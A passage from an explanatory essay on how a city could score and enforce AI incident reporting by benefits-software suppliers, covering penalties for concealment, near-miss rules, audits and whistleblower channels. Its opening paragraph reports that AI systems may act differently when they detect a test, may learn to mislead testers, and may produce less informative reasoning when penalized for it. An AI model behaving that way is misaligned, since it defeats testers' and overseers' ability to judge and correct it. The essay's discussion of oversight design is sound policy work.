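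A supplier could submit a more cautious version of its system for testing than the one it sells. The system might also behave differently when it detects a test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, a common training method, gives models an incentive to mislead testers, and that there is no reliable way to minimize this yet. Training against warning signs can make the problem worse. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A supplier that trained its agent to produce clean logs could therefore pass an audit with a system that was no safer.

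Tests also catch common failures far more often than rare ones, so the city still needs suppliers to report what they see in daily use. A buyer that only audits gives suppliers little reason to report.

| Design | Reason to report a known incident | Reason to look for more | What the buyer must find out itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction for prompt reports | Strong if discovery is likely | None, unless protection depends on monitoring | Whether the supplier hid anything |
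| Separate marks | Moderate | Weak | How dangerous the system is |
| Response and recurrence | Moderate | Weak | When the supplier first knew |
| Adjusted rates | None either way | Weak | The supplier's detection rate |
| Confidential channel | Moderate | Some, if the shared findings are useful | Which supplier is dangerous |
| Audits and tests | None either way | Strong for common faults, weak for rare ones | Almost everything |

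### When a hazard should block the award

Under any scoring design, the city shouldn't award the contract to a supplier whose system has a severe, unfixed hazard, no matter who reported it. Exempting hazards that suppliers report themselves would encourage honesty, but families would lose their payments because of a fault the city knew about.

The limit works only if someone can enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework on this point. Under the framework, a US government center would evaluate AI models before release but couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A city is in a better position because it can refuse to sign a contract.

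Because of the limit, suppliers will still fear reporting their worst cases. Suppose a supplier expects to win a contract worth $5 million in profit and finds a severe fault a week before the award. Reporting it would lose the whole $5 million. If the chance of discovery is 25%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper, and a small firm doesn't have that much to lose.

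The city can reduce this fear by postponing the award for, say, 60 days so the supplier can fix the fault, then retesting the system. Reporting might then cut the supplier's chance of winning by only ten percentage points, which would cost it $500,000 on average. A $2 million penalty for concealment would be about enough to deter it from hiding the fault. Postponement won't help a supplier that doesn't know how to fix the fault, and that supplier has the strongest reason to hide it.

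### A sample rule

A workable rule would probably combine several of the designs. The city in the earlier example could keep its 90 points for price and quality and use the other ten like this:

1. No supplier can win while its system has a severe hazard, until the supplier has fixed it and the city has retested the system.
2. Danger (6 points): independent checkers examine a random sample of the payments that each system stopped. The supplier loses one point for every half percent of them that were wrong.
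3. Finding (2 points): the supplier earns these in proportion to the share of those errors that it had already reported, within 15 days of when it knew or should have known. A report counts only if it identifies a wrong decision and explains the error. If the checkers find no errors, the supplier gets both points.
4. Fixing (2 points): the supplier earns these in proportion to the share of known causes that it fixed on time and that didn't recur.
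5. Suppliers list near misses once a month, and the city doesn't score them.
6. A supplier that knowingly conceals an incident loses all ten points in every city tender for three years.

In the earlier comparison, A had 10 incidents and reported eight, while B had 30 and reported three. Suppose all of these incidents were wrongly stopped payments, each system stopped 1,000 payments in the year, and the checkers examined 500 of each supplier's stopped payments. On average they would find five of A's errors and 15 of B's. Suppose also that A had already reported four of its five and B two of its 15, and that both had fixed every cause they knew about.

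| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | 82 | 78 |
| Danger | 4 | 0 |
| Finding | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Fixing | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 89.6 | 80.3 |
| Total with one point off per reported incident | 84 | 85 |

B would win by one point under the old rule, but A wins by more than nine under the sample rule. A's reports don't affect its danger score, so A would lose 1.6 points by withholding them and gain nothing. Chance could easily move A's danger score by a point in either direction, but that wouldn't change the winner.

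Supplier B still gets full marks for fixing because it had found only a few faults to fix, which is one reason to give fixing few points. The checks also cost money, since 1,000 cases at half an hour each take 500 hours. The suppliers' earlier customers would have to give the checkers access to their files, and a new supplier would need to run a trial first.

Suppose supplier C sends the city 600 reports about slow responses and misspelled names. These don't raise its score, because the rule doesn't reward the number of reports. C might then try reporting all 1,000 stopped payments as possible errors, to make sure it included every real one. But it would have to say that each decision was wrong and explain why, and if 20 were wrong, 980 of its explanations would be false.

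C could also bury a severe hazard on page 70 of a long report. The city should require each report to begin with the most serious harm, and should treat a buried hazard as concealment.

### Should companies get credit for obeying the law?

EU law will require suppliers of benefits systems to report serious incidents whether or not a city awards points for it. Critics can reasonably ask why a company should be better off for doing what the law already requires. Protecting companies that report may also be politically difficult. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's essay, noted that pilots file reports partly to get limited immunity. He thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers and voters to offer AI companies the same immunity after this summer's incidents.

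The critics are right that a legal duty to report should carry a penalty for ignoring it. Wei and Heim note that such penalties may work in mandatory systems, while voluntary systems often give reporters limited protection from liability. A city could likewise penalize suppliers that miss a legally required report, and reward suppliers only for reporting near misses and explaining incidents thoroughly.

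But a legal duty doesn't guarantee honest reports. Wei and Heim describe how, when the US road-safety regulator's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed and answered questions misleadingly. One later recalled its cars for problems it had said were not safety issues. A city that deducts points for required reports gives suppliers a reason to do the same.

The sample rule does give credit for some reports that the law requires. The city could instead start every supplier with the two points for finding errors and deduct them for unreported errors. The scores would be identical, so this part of the objection is mostly about how the rule looks. The rule also gives full marks to a supplier with no errors, which avoids the unfairness of giving a supplier with many incidents more chances to earn credit.

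### What recent AI proposals would change

A city's rule applies only to its own suppliers, but several recent proposals would change reporting across the industry. They differ most on near misses.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI research institute, recommends making developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such a rule would probably have required a report to California officials about the Hugging Face break-in, which they said fell below the current threshold.

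Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) favors narrow legal duties to report incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses. The forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could overlook the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Bloomberg Government describes a similar proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, to require reports of events such as deaths and disruptions of critical infrastructure and leave near-miss reports voluntary.

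The forum's members benefit from narrow duties because they would have to file these reports, but their worry about volume is reasonable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so a supplier with 20 harmful incidents a year could have 6,000 near misses. But the railroads show how few companies may join a voluntary scheme. In contrast, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit about 90% of the reports in the main US medical-device database. A sensible compromise would be to require near misses in a monthly file that software can sort, with no penalty for its contents. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the research that companies shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses.

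Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine industries, also suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems. For example, a city could send reports of near misses to an outside body and reports of harmful incidents to the official who manages the contract.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. EU law doesn't require an outside investigation, and OpenAI decided which 18 days the researchers could examine after the Hugging Face break-in. An independent finding on the cause would help buyers more than a longer report from the supplier. GovAI also wants developers to plan repairs and someone to check that they make them.

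Safe harbor proposals differ in whom they protect. GovAI recommends pilot programs that protect companies for candid, early reports, which seems wise given how little evidence exists for AI. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest the EU could add aviation's combination of compulsory and non-punitive reporting to its AI rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for safe harbors for outside evaluators, which would protect a researcher, but not the company, when the researcher finds a fault in the company's model. The Institute for Security and Technology would keep companies liable for severe harm and would not give them a blanket safe harbor. These ideas can work together if the protection covers reporting and not the harm.

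Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can backfire and that reports could lead to lawsuits. The Future Society's Caroline Jeanmarie replied that taking part in a reporting system gives a company evidence that it acted responsibly. California has used OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit against the company, which supports Thierer's worry about litigation, though a court hasn't yet decided how much the disclosures count against OpenAI.

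The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, deals with evaluation and reporting. Two representatives introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

### Raising the chance of discovery

All of these rules work better when a hidden incident is likely to come out, and outside auditors could make that more likely. The six companies that signed September's White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A new Illinois law will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's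 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Neither the accord nor the Illinois law will put an auditor inside a small firm that sells benefits software. They could still help a city if the software runs on an audited model and the auditor can tell customers what it finds. Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest because they think New York's AI law gives some organizations reasons to avoid reporting. A city could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor and billing the supplier.

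A supplier's employees often know about an incident long before an auditor does. If ten of them know and each has a 5% chance of telling the city, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A city could give suppliers' staff a confidential contact and refuse contracts with firms whose nondisclosure agreements cover incidents.

Staff will use such a contact only if they don't expect to lose their jobs for it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after the accord was signed. One of them had been a point of contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side. Whoever is right, employees at other companies may now be more careful about what they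 tell an auditor.

Users and affected families can report incidents that nobody at the supplier has noticed, but for most of them reporting is still hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three accept anonymous reports. Even AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report. The team's own system lets a person send one report to several organizations, but in July it was still at the demonstration stage and reached only a few of them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

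More simply, a city could state in every letter that stops a payment that an AI system was involved, and give a number to call. If one in five wrongly refused families called, and the city traced each call back to the system, concealing an incident would cost the supplier $600,000 on average at the earlier $3 million penalty, compared with $500,000 for reporting it. The families would also get their payments back sooner.
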